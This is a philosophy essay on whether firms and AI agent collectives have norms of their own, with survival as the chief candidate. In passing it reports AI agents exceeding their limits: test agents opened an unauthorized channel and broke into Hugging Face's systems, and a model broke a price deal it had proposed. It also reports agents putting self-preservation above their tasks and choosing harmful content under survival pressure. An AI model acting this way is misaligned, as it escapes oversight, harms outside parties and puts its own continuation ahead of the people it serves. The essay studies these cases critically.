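Suppose some residents form a committee to campaign for a new tram line, which the city will vote on in June. Donations pay for leaflets and a small staff, and the leaflets bring in more donations and volunteers. If any of these stops, the others soon decline. A treasurer cuts spending when the bank balance gets low. The committee is closed, precarious and self-regulating, so it meets the third premise as well as most firms do.

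Ten days before the vote on a tram line, the campaign committee has 40,000 euros and spends all of it on advertisements. By the standard of survival this is reckless, because it brings the committee close to failure. Everyone involved thinks anything else would be foolish. The tram line wins, and the committee dissolves as planned.

A second committee holds back half of its money as a precaution and narrowly loses. It then carries on for years, asking for donations by letter and using them to pay the people who write the letters. If survival is the norm, this committee has done better than the first.

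Lewis-Martin lets members add norms of their own only within the limits of viability. Those limits can allow a norm of closing on Sundays, but not the first committee's norm of dissolving after the vote. A defender therefore can't explain that norm as one the members added.

Another possible reply is that the committee is organized as a campaign, which can't continue once there is nothing left to vote on. Ending in June is then not a failure, just as the human chain on the beach doesn't fail when the swimmer is safe and everyone lets go. This seems right in both cases, but it makes survival a means, worth having until the vote or the rescue. Nobody would call a chain that took an hour to rescue the swimmer more successful than one that took five minutes, even though it lasted longer.

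One could also consistently accept the conclusion that the letter-writing committee flourishes by its own standard, even though the residents have every reason to shut it down. This fits Lewis-Martin's interest in groups that turn against the people in them. But then calling something an intrinsic norm of an organization would no longer give anyone a reason to respect it.

Biology has similar cases. A bee that stings an intruder dies, which Stapleton and Froese explain by the needs of the colony. A committee that belongs to a political party might likewise give up its existence for the party's sake. But the tram committee ought to spend the money even though it doesn't belong to anything larger.

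Groups can also have norms unrelated to how long the group lasts. Tomczyk takes the example of a queue from the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass. A queue gets people to wait their turn, which no single person in it has the power to do. It hasn't failed when it disappears after the last person is served.

Some enactive theorists explain social norms without reference to a group's survival. *Levels and Norm-Development* describes a model in which such norms arise from a tension between what suits each person and what suits the interaction between them. People first adjust their own movements, and later have to adjust them jointly. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs, for instance, may begin by slowing down for each other and end up with a joint rule, lasting no longer than the job, to stop at every landing.

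Steiner and Stewart (2009), in *From autonomy to heteronomy (and back)*, start from larger structures. They contrast the idea that society consists of interactions between autonomous individuals with the stronger idea that a truly social domain is always defined by a set of structural norms. Stapleton and Froese observe that such norms come from outside each person who grows up with them, through cultural tradition. A child who learns to queue, for example, follows a norm that she didn't make and that no particular queue needed for its survival.

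The tram committee's standard of success was to win the vote, and it got that standard from the residents who founded it.

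## Whether an organization's norms belong to its founders, owners or members

Perhaps every organization, like the tram committee, gets its standards from people, who might be its founders, owners or members. A firm would then be like a complicated thermostat, keeping to a target that people set for it.

### Founders and their charters

Founders usually write down what an organization is for, and members or courts can hold later managers to it. Suppose a bakery's founder writes in its charter that it exists to supply cheap bread to a poor neighborhood. Sixty years later, the neighborhood is rich and the bakery sells sourdough to tourists at eight euros a loaf. It has failed by the founder's standard. Anyone who thinks organizations have only derived norms will add that the bakery never had a standard of its own, and that people who call it a success are judging it by somebody else's wishes.

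One reason to attribute a firm's norms to people rather than to the firm itself is that firms are human inventions. But people have also partly designed farm animals. Breeders have selected meat chickens for rapid growth, and some of the birds become so heavy so young that they can hardly walk. A lame chicken that reaches its slaughter weight on time meets the breeder's standard, but it is still badly off, whether or not any breeder has considered its welfare. It has needs of its own even though people partly designed it.

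Breeders started with birds that already had needs, whereas the founder of a firm starts with people, money and paper. This difference does not undermine the comparison, because a bacterium that chemists assembled from bottled ingredients would need sugar just as much as a natural one does. The example of the chicken therefore removes an objection to intrinsic norms in firms, but it gives no reason to believe that the bakery has any. For that we would have to return to the argument from survival.

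Founders also lose control of what they founded. Morrison and Mota write in *A Theory of Organizational Purpose* that people in a new organization may improvise or follow a charismatic leader, but that the organization matures when the intentions that guide their work no longer belong to particular individuals. This can happen because people write policies and manuals, settle into habits that nobody planned, or develop a shared way of talking about what they hope to achieve.

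Sometimes an organization's original purpose disappears. Franklin Roosevelt founded the American charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. Once there were polio vaccines, its leaders turned to birth defects. Their decisions, rather than Roosevelt's purpose, explain what the charity has done since then. The case counts against the view that founders are the lasting source of an organization's norms, but it leaves open that the norms come from other people.

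### Owners who close a healthy firm

Shareholders can vote to dissolve a profitable company, just as the owner of a solvent bakery can close it when she retires. Hardly anybody objects that closing a business harms the business itself, which suggests that its survival was good only for the people who wanted it to exist.

The owners' power to close a company doesn't show that its norms belong to them. Similarly, a farmer's power to slaughter a healthy cow doesn't show that the cow has nothing to lose, and the same reasoning applies to an AI system that somebody can shut down.

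The lack of objections is better evidence, since many people do object on behalf of cows. In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler compares a coal company with a person who drives a gas-guzzling car. Both spread misinformation about the climate, and he supposes they do equal damage. The driver may deserve anger, but killing or maiming them would be far too harsh. Shutting the company down or splitting it up, the nearest corporate equivalents, seems quite acceptable.

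This is a good reason to think that we owe companies less than we owe people, but it doesn't show that nothing is good or bad for a company. People who wash their hands kill bacteria without regret, and defenders of intrinsic norms still hold that sugar is good for a bacterium. Likewise, things could be good or bad for a company without giving its owners a reason to spare it.

Owners also differ from farmers because a farmer is clearly outside the cow, whereas the law can treat a shareholders' vote to dissolve a company as the company's own decision. If the vote is the company's decision, the company has ended itself by following its own rules. Anyone who thinks survival is a company's most basic norm has to call this a failure. People also act against their own good, so that view isn't absurd, but it is odd to say that a company fails by its own standard when its own procedure has worked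 as it should.

Owners can't be the source of every organization's norms, because many universities and charities have no shareholders. Milton Friedman held that firms exist to serve their shareholders. Morrison and Mota explain that some economists support this view by assuming that markets ought to use resources efficiently. Under restrictive conditions, markets do so when firms maximize value for shareholders. On this defense, a firm ought to enrich its owners because this benefits society, so even the norm of serving owners doesn't ultimately come from them.

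### Judgments that only people can make

The bakery's members do all the noticing and judging, whoever founded or owns it. The American philosopher John Searle's distinction between *intrinsic* and *as-if* intentionality sharpens this objection. Philosophers call beliefs and desires "intentional" because they are about something. A thirsty woman has intrinsic intentionality because she really wants water, whatever anyone else says about her. When a gardener calls a lawn thirsty, this is only as-if intentionality, because the grass behaves a little as though it wanted water but wants nothing. Searle held that we have no notion of intrinsic intentionality apart from states that could in principle become conscious.

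Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argued that people who regard companies as moral agents have misunderstood as-if intentionality. On this view, a bakery's owner can literally want to open on Sundays, but the bakery can only be described as if it wanted to. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the dispute behind this argument. Peter French had argued that a company is itself an agent because its organizational chart and decision rules combine what individuals intend and do into a corporate decision. Velasquez answered that actions always originate in members, whose intentions the company carries out and also shapes. He later added that we ascribe intentions to groups either by analogy with people or because somebody, such as a lawmaker, has declared that we should treat a group as if it had them.

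Velasquez is right that a person has to perform every act, but his concession about shaping is significant. Suppose an insurance clerk rejects an application because the company's formula requires it, though she thinks the applicant is a good risk. She does intend to reject it, but to explain why she rejected this applicant and accepted the next, we need the formula rather than her opinion of them.

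Searle's test is also open to doubt. Dennett's (1993) *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* treated consciousness as an advanced or derived phenomenon, not as the foundation of all intentionality. The test also excludes bacteria as well as firms, since a bacterium presumably has no conscious states and so seeks sugar only in the as-if sense. Anyone who still thinks the bacterium has an intrinsic norm can't appeal to Searle to deny one to the bakery. A skeptic can consistently deny both, but that objection is no longer specific to organizations.

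Steiner and Stewart give a different reason to doubt that members are the source of an organization's norms. They argue that all truly social life involves structural norms, which are impersonal, culturally inherited and largely independent of the individuals who follow them. Even an ordinary conversation depends on unwritten rules, such as taking an interest in what the other person says. Such rules make actions possible as well as restricting them, since nobody could castle in chess or go bankrupt without existing rules. Steiner and Stewart therefore think that full autonomy requires "heteronomy", the acceptance of norms that come from elsewhere.

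The members' objection is weaker if this is right. When a bookkeeper judges that the bakery is insolvent, the judgment is hers, but she didn't invent the standard and can't change it by thinking differently. Cowley and Gahrn-Andersen doubt that people simply receive shared norms. In their view, infants gradually learn to use their own experience skillfully and to connect cultural resources such as language with what is happening around them. This changes how we explain the bookkeeper's learning of the standard, but she still didn't invent it.

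A bakery's bookkeeping standards come from a profession and from the law, not from the bakery, and they apply to every bakery in the country. If these norms aren't the bookkeeper's own because they existed before her, then they aren't the bakery's own either, since they also existed before the bakery. This is a problem for anyone who wants to say that firms have their own norms.

### Three judges and one contract

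The members' objection would be strongest if a group's views were simply the views of most of its members. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that they can't always be, using an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

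| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. If they vote only on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the other two questions and then apply the law to the results, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think the defendant isn't liable. If they vote on all three questions, the court's answers contradict each other.

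In another of List and Pettit's examples, a group makes a decision that every member opposes. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay raise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. The first worker doubts that the guard would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't afford the loss. All three therefore oppose the purchase. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the group votes on the conditions separately, it will buy the guard.

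List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose we want a rule that works for any combination of rational opinions and gives every member the same weight. We also want the result on each proposition to depend only on the votes on that proposition, in the same way for all of them. No such rule can guarantee complete and consistent results. The judges' votes are enough to prove this for a group of three. Let $P$ stand for "there was a valid contract" and $Q$ for "the defendant breached it". Two judges accept each of these statements:

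$$P, \qquad Q, \qquad \neg(P \land Q).$$

Because the rule treats judges alike and propositions alike, the group must accept all three statements or none. It can't accept all three, since they can't all be true. If it accepts none, it must accept their opposites, $\neg P$, $\neg Q$ and $P \land Q$, to have a complete set of views, and these can't all be true either.

A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to overrule its majority on some questions. The court can decide the first two questions by vote and let the law settle the third, which means ignoring what most of the judges think about liability. A political party faces the same choice over time. Suppose its members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September they vote on whether to cut other spending. If they want voters to take their program seriously, they may have to follow their earlier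 decisions even if most members would now vote the other way.

This supports the idea of group agency because predicting what such a party will do requires knowing its record and procedures as well as its members' current opinions. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit goes further and argues that corporations are "conversable" agents, meaning that they can state their views and answer questions about them through people authorized to speak for them. He argues that conversable agents, and therefore corporations, are fit to be held responsible.

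But the voting example doesn't support intrinsic norms, because neither verdict is better or worse for the court. The court would fail by some standard if it contradicted itself, but the obvious people to hold it to that standard are the litigants, who need to know whether the defendant has to pay. A spreadsheet could also collect the judges' votes on the first two questions and display "liable". Its output would differ from the majority's opinion on liability, as the court's verdict does, but nobody would conclude that the spreadsheet had a good of its own.

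Morrison and Mota also doubt that combining opinions explains how organizations form their views. An organization's intentions can outlast everybody who works there, so a change in the staff's opinions isn't enough to change those intentions. The staff may also have no opinion on many of the matters that come up. Nor does an organization always need to be consistent. A company may tell investors that it is about to shrink and new recruits that it is about to grow, and get away with this for years if different departments speak to each group. On this account, a contradiction becomes a problem when it hinders cooperation or makes the people involved uncomfortable.

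### Interpretation, identity and purpose

If groups can be agents, we still need to know which standards apply to them. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen looks for these standards in the way we interpret behavior. Lewis-Martin explains that she follows Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, for whom something is an agent if we can explain its actions by reasons that would justify them from its own point of view. To do this, we have to assume that it shares our norms of rationality, such as the norms against holding conflicting beliefs and acting against one's own best judgment. A firm can meet these norms because its hierarchy arranges goals as means and ends. The person who orders flour serves the baker's goal, which serves the owner's.

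Lewis-Martin objects that one can also interpret a thermostat this way, as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees and believing that it is colder. Tollefsen could reply that this interpretation is unnecessary, because one can predict everything the thermostat will do from a one-sentence description of its metal strip and switch. No such description exists for a large firm. Fourie attributes a similar argument to List, who holds that social scientists couldn't make sense of what firms, courts and states do without treating them as agents.

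He also objects that an interpreter is always outside the group. Interpretation may show what a group's norms are, but it can't explain where they come from, and it tempts us to treat groups as if they were people. He thinks this is one reason laws against corporate wrongdoing work so badly, and gives the example of slavery in chocolate production. But weak laws have other explanations, including the lobbying he himself describes.

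His point about the source of norms is harder to answer. If a firm ought to be consistent because we couldn't otherwise interpret it, the standard seems to depend on us. Tollefsen can reply that the interpretation has to fit the firm's own point of view. But a rational firm might aim at anything, including its own closure, so we can't determine what is good for it from norms of rationality.

In *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2014) thinks List and Pettit left a different kind of gap. They explain how a group turns beliefs and goals into actions and hold that groups can be accountable to others, but they don't connect the two. She argues that if we look only at how a group functions, we will judge it as we judge a machine, by whether it works efficiently, when we are most interested in the group's normative understanding of itself.

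In her account, which Lewis-Martin describes in more detail, a group's identity begins with its legal form, such as a business, a party or a university. Its members then settle how it will make decisions, and its aims complete the identity. The group acts well when its actions make sense given this identity. For example, if a company claims to respect workers' rights and then moves production to countries that hardly protect them, it loses its credibility and its coherence as an agent.

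Lewis-Martin asks what this loss of coherence amounts to, since the company will carry on as long as it makes money. He thinks cheaper labor has even made it more viable. But Pauer-Studer doesn't have to claim that an incoherent company will collapse. A man who breaks every promise goes on living, but he has still failed by a standard he accepted. Lewis-Martin's objection works only if a group's basic standard is survival, which Pauer-Studer denies. Lewis-Martin also allows that an action can be a failure even when the group survives it.

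Her account handles the tram committee well, since spending everything before the vote makes sense given the committee's aim. Its drawback is that founders and members supply most of a group's identity. The group's norms are its own in that people can hold it to them, as they can hold someone to a promise, but the norms come from its founders and members.

Morrison and Mota argue that the purpose of any organization is to sustain a "corporate mind", their term for its lasting beliefs and intentions. This purpose doesn't come from any particular founder, owner or member. Their example is a person who wants to build an airport that will take 40 years to finish. An investor has good reason to doubt that this person will live long enough or can manage the work, and a supplier won't plan to provide thousands of tons of cement on the word of somebody who may soon retire. An organization can solve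 the problem because its plans don't depend on one person's life.

The people who act for an organization may disagree with its corporate mind. A doctor, for example, may disagree with her hospital's policy on birth control, but patients and colleagues can rely on the hospital only if her work there follows the policy. Morrison and Mota judge governance by whether an organization's intentions, statements and actions agree, regardless of whether its purpose is moral. By that standard, they say, a murder-for-hire firm could be well governed and a charity that brings medicine to earthquake victims badly governed.

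In this theory, an organization's survival matters only as a means of sustaining its intentions. If those intentions no longer help anyone cooperate, Morrison and Mota think the organization should arguably disband. The tram committee reaches that point once the city has voted.

On this theory, an organization's norms might belong to everyone who relies on it. The airport's investors and suppliers, and eventually its passengers, need it to meet its commitments, and many of them are neither owners nor members. This is a better answer than founders, owners or members alone. However, it explains what organizations are good for without giving any reason to think that anything is good for the organization itself.

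### Whether a norm needs someone to feel it

Leffler argues that a company's wishes count for so little because it has no experiences. He compares companies to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function as people do but feel nothing. A company may have something that works like a belief or a desire, but he holds that a mental state is real only if whoever has it could experience it, and that companies therefore only mimic agents like us.

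Leffler supports this with a hypothetical wage dispute. Workers want a 5 percent raise, while their employers want to invest the money. Either outcome would satisfy desires equally, and nothing else, such as employment or long-run profits, depends on the choice. Leffler thinks a president who had to decide should obviously side with the workers. He is more confident of this than of any theory that puts companies on a par with people, so he rejects such theories.

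The judgment about the workers seems right, but his example doesn't isolate the reason for it as well as he needs. When a company gets to invest, we naturally picture shareholders who will be richer for it, and we may favor the workers because they are poorer. To rule that out, we have to imagine a company whose success benefits no human being. Hardly anyone would side with that company either, so the example probably still supports his point.

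Some philosophers think companies may have conscious experience. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true and consciousness depends on how matter is organized, suitably organized groups are probably conscious. Leffler answers that a theory with this consequence may be wrong. Bryce Huebner thinks conscious experience may need faster and richer connections than people can have with one another without enormous advances in technology.

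Stephanie Collins suggests that a company feels moral emotions such as guilt through its members. Leffler replies that such feelings would matter as much as ordinary human ones, yet we don't mind punishing companies very harshly. This reply overlooks the many people who do mind when innocent employees lose their jobs because of a fine. But they mind for the employees' sake, so we can explain their concern without supposing that the company suffers too.

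Even if companies feel nothing, they might still have intrinsic norms. A young tree in dry soil is doing badly, and most people who say so don't think it feels thirsty. Leffler leaves room for this possibility. He distinguishes things that are morally "respectable", whose interests limit what we may do to them, from things that are merely "notable", which we may treat as our own interests suggest. He allows that having ends might make something notable, as might being an important cultural object, and he wonders whether IKEA is such an object for Sweden, comparable to a pyramid.

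Whether norms require experience therefore depends on what a norm has to do. If it only has to be a standard by which a system can do well or badly, then trees and bacteria may have norms, and a company's lack of feeling doesn't rule them out. If it also has to give somebody a reason to care about the system for its own sake, experience is the most plausible source of that reason, and companies appear to have none.

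## Whether conclusions about firms carry over to AI collectives

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as sending an email or ordering stock, and then receives the result. Teams of these agents already run small shops. A team that has to earn money to keep running seems to be in much the same position as the bakery.

The argument from parity has two halves:

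1. If a firm has intrinsic norms because it must sustain itself, an AI collective that must sustain itself has them too.
2. If a firm must sustain itself and still has no intrinsic norms, an AI collective in the same position has none either.

The first half is fairly secure. The argument from survival relied on closure, precariousness and self-regulation, not on biological material. Someone who thinks these properties give a bakery norms must accept that a team of programs with the same properties has norms too, though they can doubt that any existing team has these properties.

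Whether the conclusion about firms carries over to AI collectives depends on why firms lack norms. If having to survive never gives anything a norm, then AI collectives don't get norms from having to survive either. Another possible reason is that the bakery's apparent needs really belong to Ana, the assistant and the owner. That reason may not apply to AI collectives, because a team of programs may contain nobody who has needs.

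### Whether agents communicate with one another

Maturana argued against Luhmann that communications can't produce one another without living people. Grothe-Hammer likewise assumed that a communication requires at least two human beings. Both views exclude messages between programs.

The sociologist Elena Esposito has relaxed the requirement for the sender, who in her idea of "artificial communication" need not understand anything. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) explains how this follows from Luhmann's theory, in which the receiver's understanding completes a communication. If a customer asks the bakery's chatbot about rye bread, treats its reply as an answer and asks whether there will be more at noon, a communication has taken place. According to Esposito, it matters that the chatbot's replies are neither fully predictable nor random. The customer has to interpret them, and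 they can change what she says next in a way that a fixed script hardly could.

Esposito doesn't credit the chatbot with beliefs, interests or responsibility. Her argument allows for a program that sends communication, but doesn't establish that a program can receive it. When one agent writes to another and no human reads the message, the second agent has to understand it. For Luhmann, understanding means distinguishing what someone said from the act of saying it.

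Judging by their behavior, current agents can do this. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated competition between vending machines in which three AI models emailed one another under pseudonyms. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An agent that receives such a proposal can discuss the price or ask whether the sender will keep to it. The second response treats the message as somebody's utterance. Luhmann also judged understanding by the next remark, but he wrote that communication would be impossible without consciousness. His followers therefore have to choose between judging agents by their replies and requiring consciousness.

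Teubner, the legal scholar who thought law could become self-producing in stages, argued in 2006 against reserving the status of actor for people and social systems. In his view, treating an electronic agent as a partner is a way to cope with uncertainty about what it will do.

Fenoglio accepts that programs take part in communication but holds that only people supply its norms. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. People assess a language model's sentences as commitments of this kind, but Fenoglio argues that the model doesn't assess anyone's commitments, including its own. Experimenters have seen conventions emerge among interacting models. Fenoglio regards these as stable patterns that count as norms only if people adopt them at some stage of oversight.

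An incident from July 2026 poses a problem for that view. Törnberg (2026) reports in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to work in isolation, found an unauthorized channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation. The conventions helped the agents coordinate all this, though no human had approved them. On Fenoglio's view, the conventions could have become norms only afterward, when people examined them.

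A better test, based on Luhmann's concept of a norm, is to look at what happens when an agent breaks a convention. The convention is a norm if the other agents object and continue to expect compliance. Researchers could search message logs for such objections. Finding them would show that agents hold one another to standards, but, as with the bakery, it would not settle whether anything is good for the collective.

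Fenoglio's point about accountability is stronger. He argues that no increase in ability could give a model normative standing, because standing is a position among others who can challenge and sanction you. He leaves open whether future institutions could put artificial systems in that position. Companies already hold a similar position, since a customer can sue a bakery over a wedding cake. Fourie classifies the legal agency of a corporation as conventional and that of an individual AI system as controversial. This difference is real, but a legislature could remove it, and doing so wouldn't settle whether bankruptcy is bad for a corporation or an AI system.

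### How a collective gets new agents

A bakery that needs another baker has to find a person it didn't make, whereas an AI agent can start another agent with a command. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a program that earns money online, for example by designing posters, pays its own running costs and launches new instances of itself. In the paper's illustration, the program earns $5 and spends $0.75.

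An agent starting another agent fits the last two steps of Varela, Maturana and Uribe's key better than anything a firm does. Even the bakery that trains school leavers needs apprentices who want to learn, whereas a new agent does not have to be persuaded. It consists of a language model, instructions and a record of what has happened so far, and the agent that starts it can supply the instructions and the record.

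An AI collective can't supply its language model in the same way. The model is a very large file of numbers that a company produced by training, and the collective can copy it. The lenient version of the key's last step allows for this, since the model resembles the catalyst in the 1974 simulation. The model helps to make every message and every new agent without changing.

This also weakens Maturana's objection. Unlike the bakery assistant, an agent is partly a product of earlier messages, because its instructions and record consist of them. Messages between agents therefore come closer to producing their own senders than human conversation does.

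How much of the work of producing a new agent a collective does itself depends on where the model runs. Many agents send every request to the model developer's computers. Starting another such agent is rather like hiring a temporary baker through an agency. A collective does more of the work if it copies a freely available model onto a server it rents.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, denies that algorithms produce themselves. Living things make their own physical parts, whereas computer engineers separate software from hardware as far as they can. A program that copies itself makes no chips or cables. Someone who thinks AI collectives produce themselves could reply that their parts are running agents, not chips, but this chooses the parts to fit the definition, as Luhmann's supporters did when they counted communications as the parts of a society.

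Another difficulty is deciding where an AI collective ends. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that physical facts alone don't determine what a machine computes or where the computing system ends, so an observer has to decide. They are writing about consciousness, but a collective that needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings would also fail Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition.

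The closure test avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require anyone to decide what a process computes. Suppose one agent finds customers who need translations and another does the translating. If the first crashes, the team soon can't pay for its server, and the translating stops. The translating depends on finding customers just as a bakery's baking depends on selling bread.

### A daily fee of two dollars

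It is harder than it looks to tell whether a collective must really earn money to keep running. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated vending machine business in which an agent starts with 500 dollars. The agent emails wholesalers, orders drinks and snacks, sets prices and pays a daily fee of 2 dollars. A second agent, standing in for a human worker or a robot, stocks the machine and collects the cash. The run ends early if the main agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

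The budget constraint here is weak, although the setup resembles a small firm with a hard one. An agent that did nothing had enough money for 250 days, while o3-mini, the model that lasted longest, reached day 222. The score measured the agent's net worth at the end rather than how long it survived.

On that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2,218 dollars over five runs, while the one human who tried the task made 844. Every model had runs that went wrong. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a delivery date wrong, failed to stock the machine and wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. Because of this mistake, it sent messages about imminent collapse and announced that it was closing. When its account was still charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

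Newer versions are more demanding. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The test's developer, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In the competition reported in August 2026, in which rival models shared one busy street, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. *AutoVend* (2026) runs for 180 days and adds rent, wages and fines for expired goods. Its prompt instructs the agent each morning to keep running the business to maximize net assets, so the designers supplied that goal too.

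Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried the idea in a real office. In the first phase of its *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month. The model was instructed to make a profit and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss.

The second phase used newer models and better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared and that the business spread to New York and London. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper, Claudius, a manager called Seymour Cash and a colleague that designed merchandise. The manager turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped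 more than the manager did.

The collective still depended on people to recruit its members, stack its shelves and approve its purchases. When a member of staff convinced Claudius that an employee named Mihir had won an election for chief executive, the project's overseers took back control. In Luhmann's terms, an organization's own later decisions settle who holds which office, but here outsiders made that decision.

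The shop also had a soft budget constraint in Kornai's sense. It lost money in the first phase, and Anthropic responded by giving it a better model.

### Rules and costs

If an agent doesn't pay a real running cost, someone is worse off, which isn't true of a survival rule set by a designer. The 2 dollar fee in Vending-Bench is such a rule, because it exists only in the simulation and nobody loses money if the agent doesn't pay it. A run does have a real cost, since it uses about 25 million tokens, the units of text in which providers usually measure and price the use of a model. But the agent doesn't pay for these tokens, however much it earns.

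Some businesses do face the real cost. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) describes an AI-managed café that makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the AI's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. The café has other bills too, so it can stay open only on savings or somebody else's money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that an AI-run shop in San Francisco was also losing money fast in September.

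Other developers have tried to build agents that need no backer. The cryptocurrency publication Bankless describes Automaton, an agent that holds its own digital money and buys its own computing. It checks its balance regularly, spends less when the balance is low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. Deleting the instruction to stop would not keep it running, because it still could not buy computing.

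| Case | Cost of running | What happens when revenue falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | A simulated fee | A rule ends the run, and nobody has lost the fee |
| Project Vend | Real goods and computing | Anthropic keeps the shop going |
| Stockholm café | Tokens and other bills | Savings or a backer must cover the loss |
| Automaton | Computing that it buys itself | It economizes, then stops |
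| Ordinary bakery | Flour, wages and rent | It uses up its savings and credit, then closes |

*Self-Sovereign Agent* states the condition for paying one's own way as

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ge C_{\text{inf}}+C_{\text{tool}}+C_{\text{cloud}}+C_{\text{tx}}+C_{\text{retry}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is expected revenue over some period. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, making payments and repeating failed attempts. Suppose the translation team expects 620 euros a month and spends 400, 60, 90, 10 and 40 on these items, or 600 in total. It pays its way. If the price of running the model rises by 10 percent, its costs reach 640 and it no longer does.

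Like the clothing company, an agent that expects only to break even isn't safe. *Self-Sovereign Agent* also points out that the company hosting the agent can shut it down no matter how much money the agent has. The bakery faced a similar danger from the only mill that ground rye, so the two cases match quite closely here.

Firms and AI collectives differ more in whether they can restart after stopping. An AI agent that runs out of money can resume where it left off if somebody has kept its files and later pays for a server. The creator of Automaton, who writes under the name Sigil, therefore slightly overstates the case in saying of such an agent, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Nobody can restart a cell that has dissolved. A closed bakery is somewhere in between, since its staff scatter and forget what they knew about one another's work.

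A running collective can still be precarious even if it can be restarted after it stops. Some bacteria form spores and revive years later, but they need food once they are active. The possibility of a restart does suggest that running out of money may harm an AI collective less than it harms a bakery.

### Behavior that resembles a wish to survive

Some researchers think agents already act on their own survival norms. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated world modeled on Sugarscape, a program in which simple creatures must gather sugar to live. The agents sometimes put their own preservation ahead of finishing a task. The paper concludes that sufficiently autonomous agents may operate as "quasi-biological entities" with survival imperatives and economic interests. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports that agents that needed energy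 to keep operating began to produce, trade and give one another temporary support without explicit economic instructions.

These results count against the simplest skeptical view, that agents do only what their prompts tell them. But the designers decided that low energy would stop an agent, and the models had learned from human writing, in which people who are running out of food usually look for more. The agents' behavior may therefore reflect human norms rather than any need of their own.

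*MemeEconomy* (2026) compares agents that choose internet memes under low economic pressure with agents whose situation the experimenters frame as a matter of survival. Every model tested chose harmful memes substantially more often under the survival framing. Frontier models acknowledged the harm in their written reasoning under low pressure but stopped doing so under the survival framing. An experimenter's framing is enough to change what an agent does, so such behavior alone can't establish that the agent needs anything.

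The survival-instinct study suggests that survival pressure might make agents cooperative, because society would give resources to agents that share its values. But Lewis-Martin's argument about ethical cotton and *MemeEconomy* both suggest that survival pressure rewards good conduct only where that conduct brings in resources.

Engineers can also build self-regulation in deliberately. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes agents that monitor internal variables such as energy, heat and uncertainty. One version gives the agent a reward of

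$$r_t=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda c_H,$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for doing its job, $c_H$ is a penalty that grows as the internal variables leave their preferred range, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel, and the trip would drain its battery enough to incur a penalty of 4. With $\lambda=1$ the trip is worth 6 points and the robot goes. With $\lambda=3$ it is worth −2 and the robot recharges instead.

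Such a robot resembles the bacterium more than a thermostat does, because its behavior depends on its own condition. Candia-Rivera nevertheless denies that artificial systems have any existential concern. One reason to agree is that the same equation works for any variable. If an engineer attached the penalty to the number of blue boxes in view, the robot would regulate that number in the same way, though nobody would think it needed to. The battery differs because the robot stops when its battery is empty. The case for a norm therefore rests on the robot's need for charge, and the equation adds nothing to it.

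Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behavior from whether the standards it uses are its own. They argue that a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, can evaluate its own behavior, but its standards come from the designer who defines the reward. They consider norms that arise from an agent's own organization "unrealized" in AI so far. They also ask what an artificial agent would have to maintain. It might be its battery, its hardware or what it has learned, and these can conflict. For example, the translation team could save money by deleting its records, but it would then survive as a worse translator.

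Jaeger goes further, claiming that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. He may be right about where goals originate, but the example of the lame chicken showed that being designed doesn't rule out having needs. His better argument is that algorithms don't manufacture themselves. It would also exclude firms, so in this respect it supports parity between firms and AI collectives.

### Members with no life outside

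Much of the difficulty about firms came from people like Ana, who pays rent, sings in a choir and could work somewhere other than the bakery. Their own needs explain why anyone wants the bakery open.

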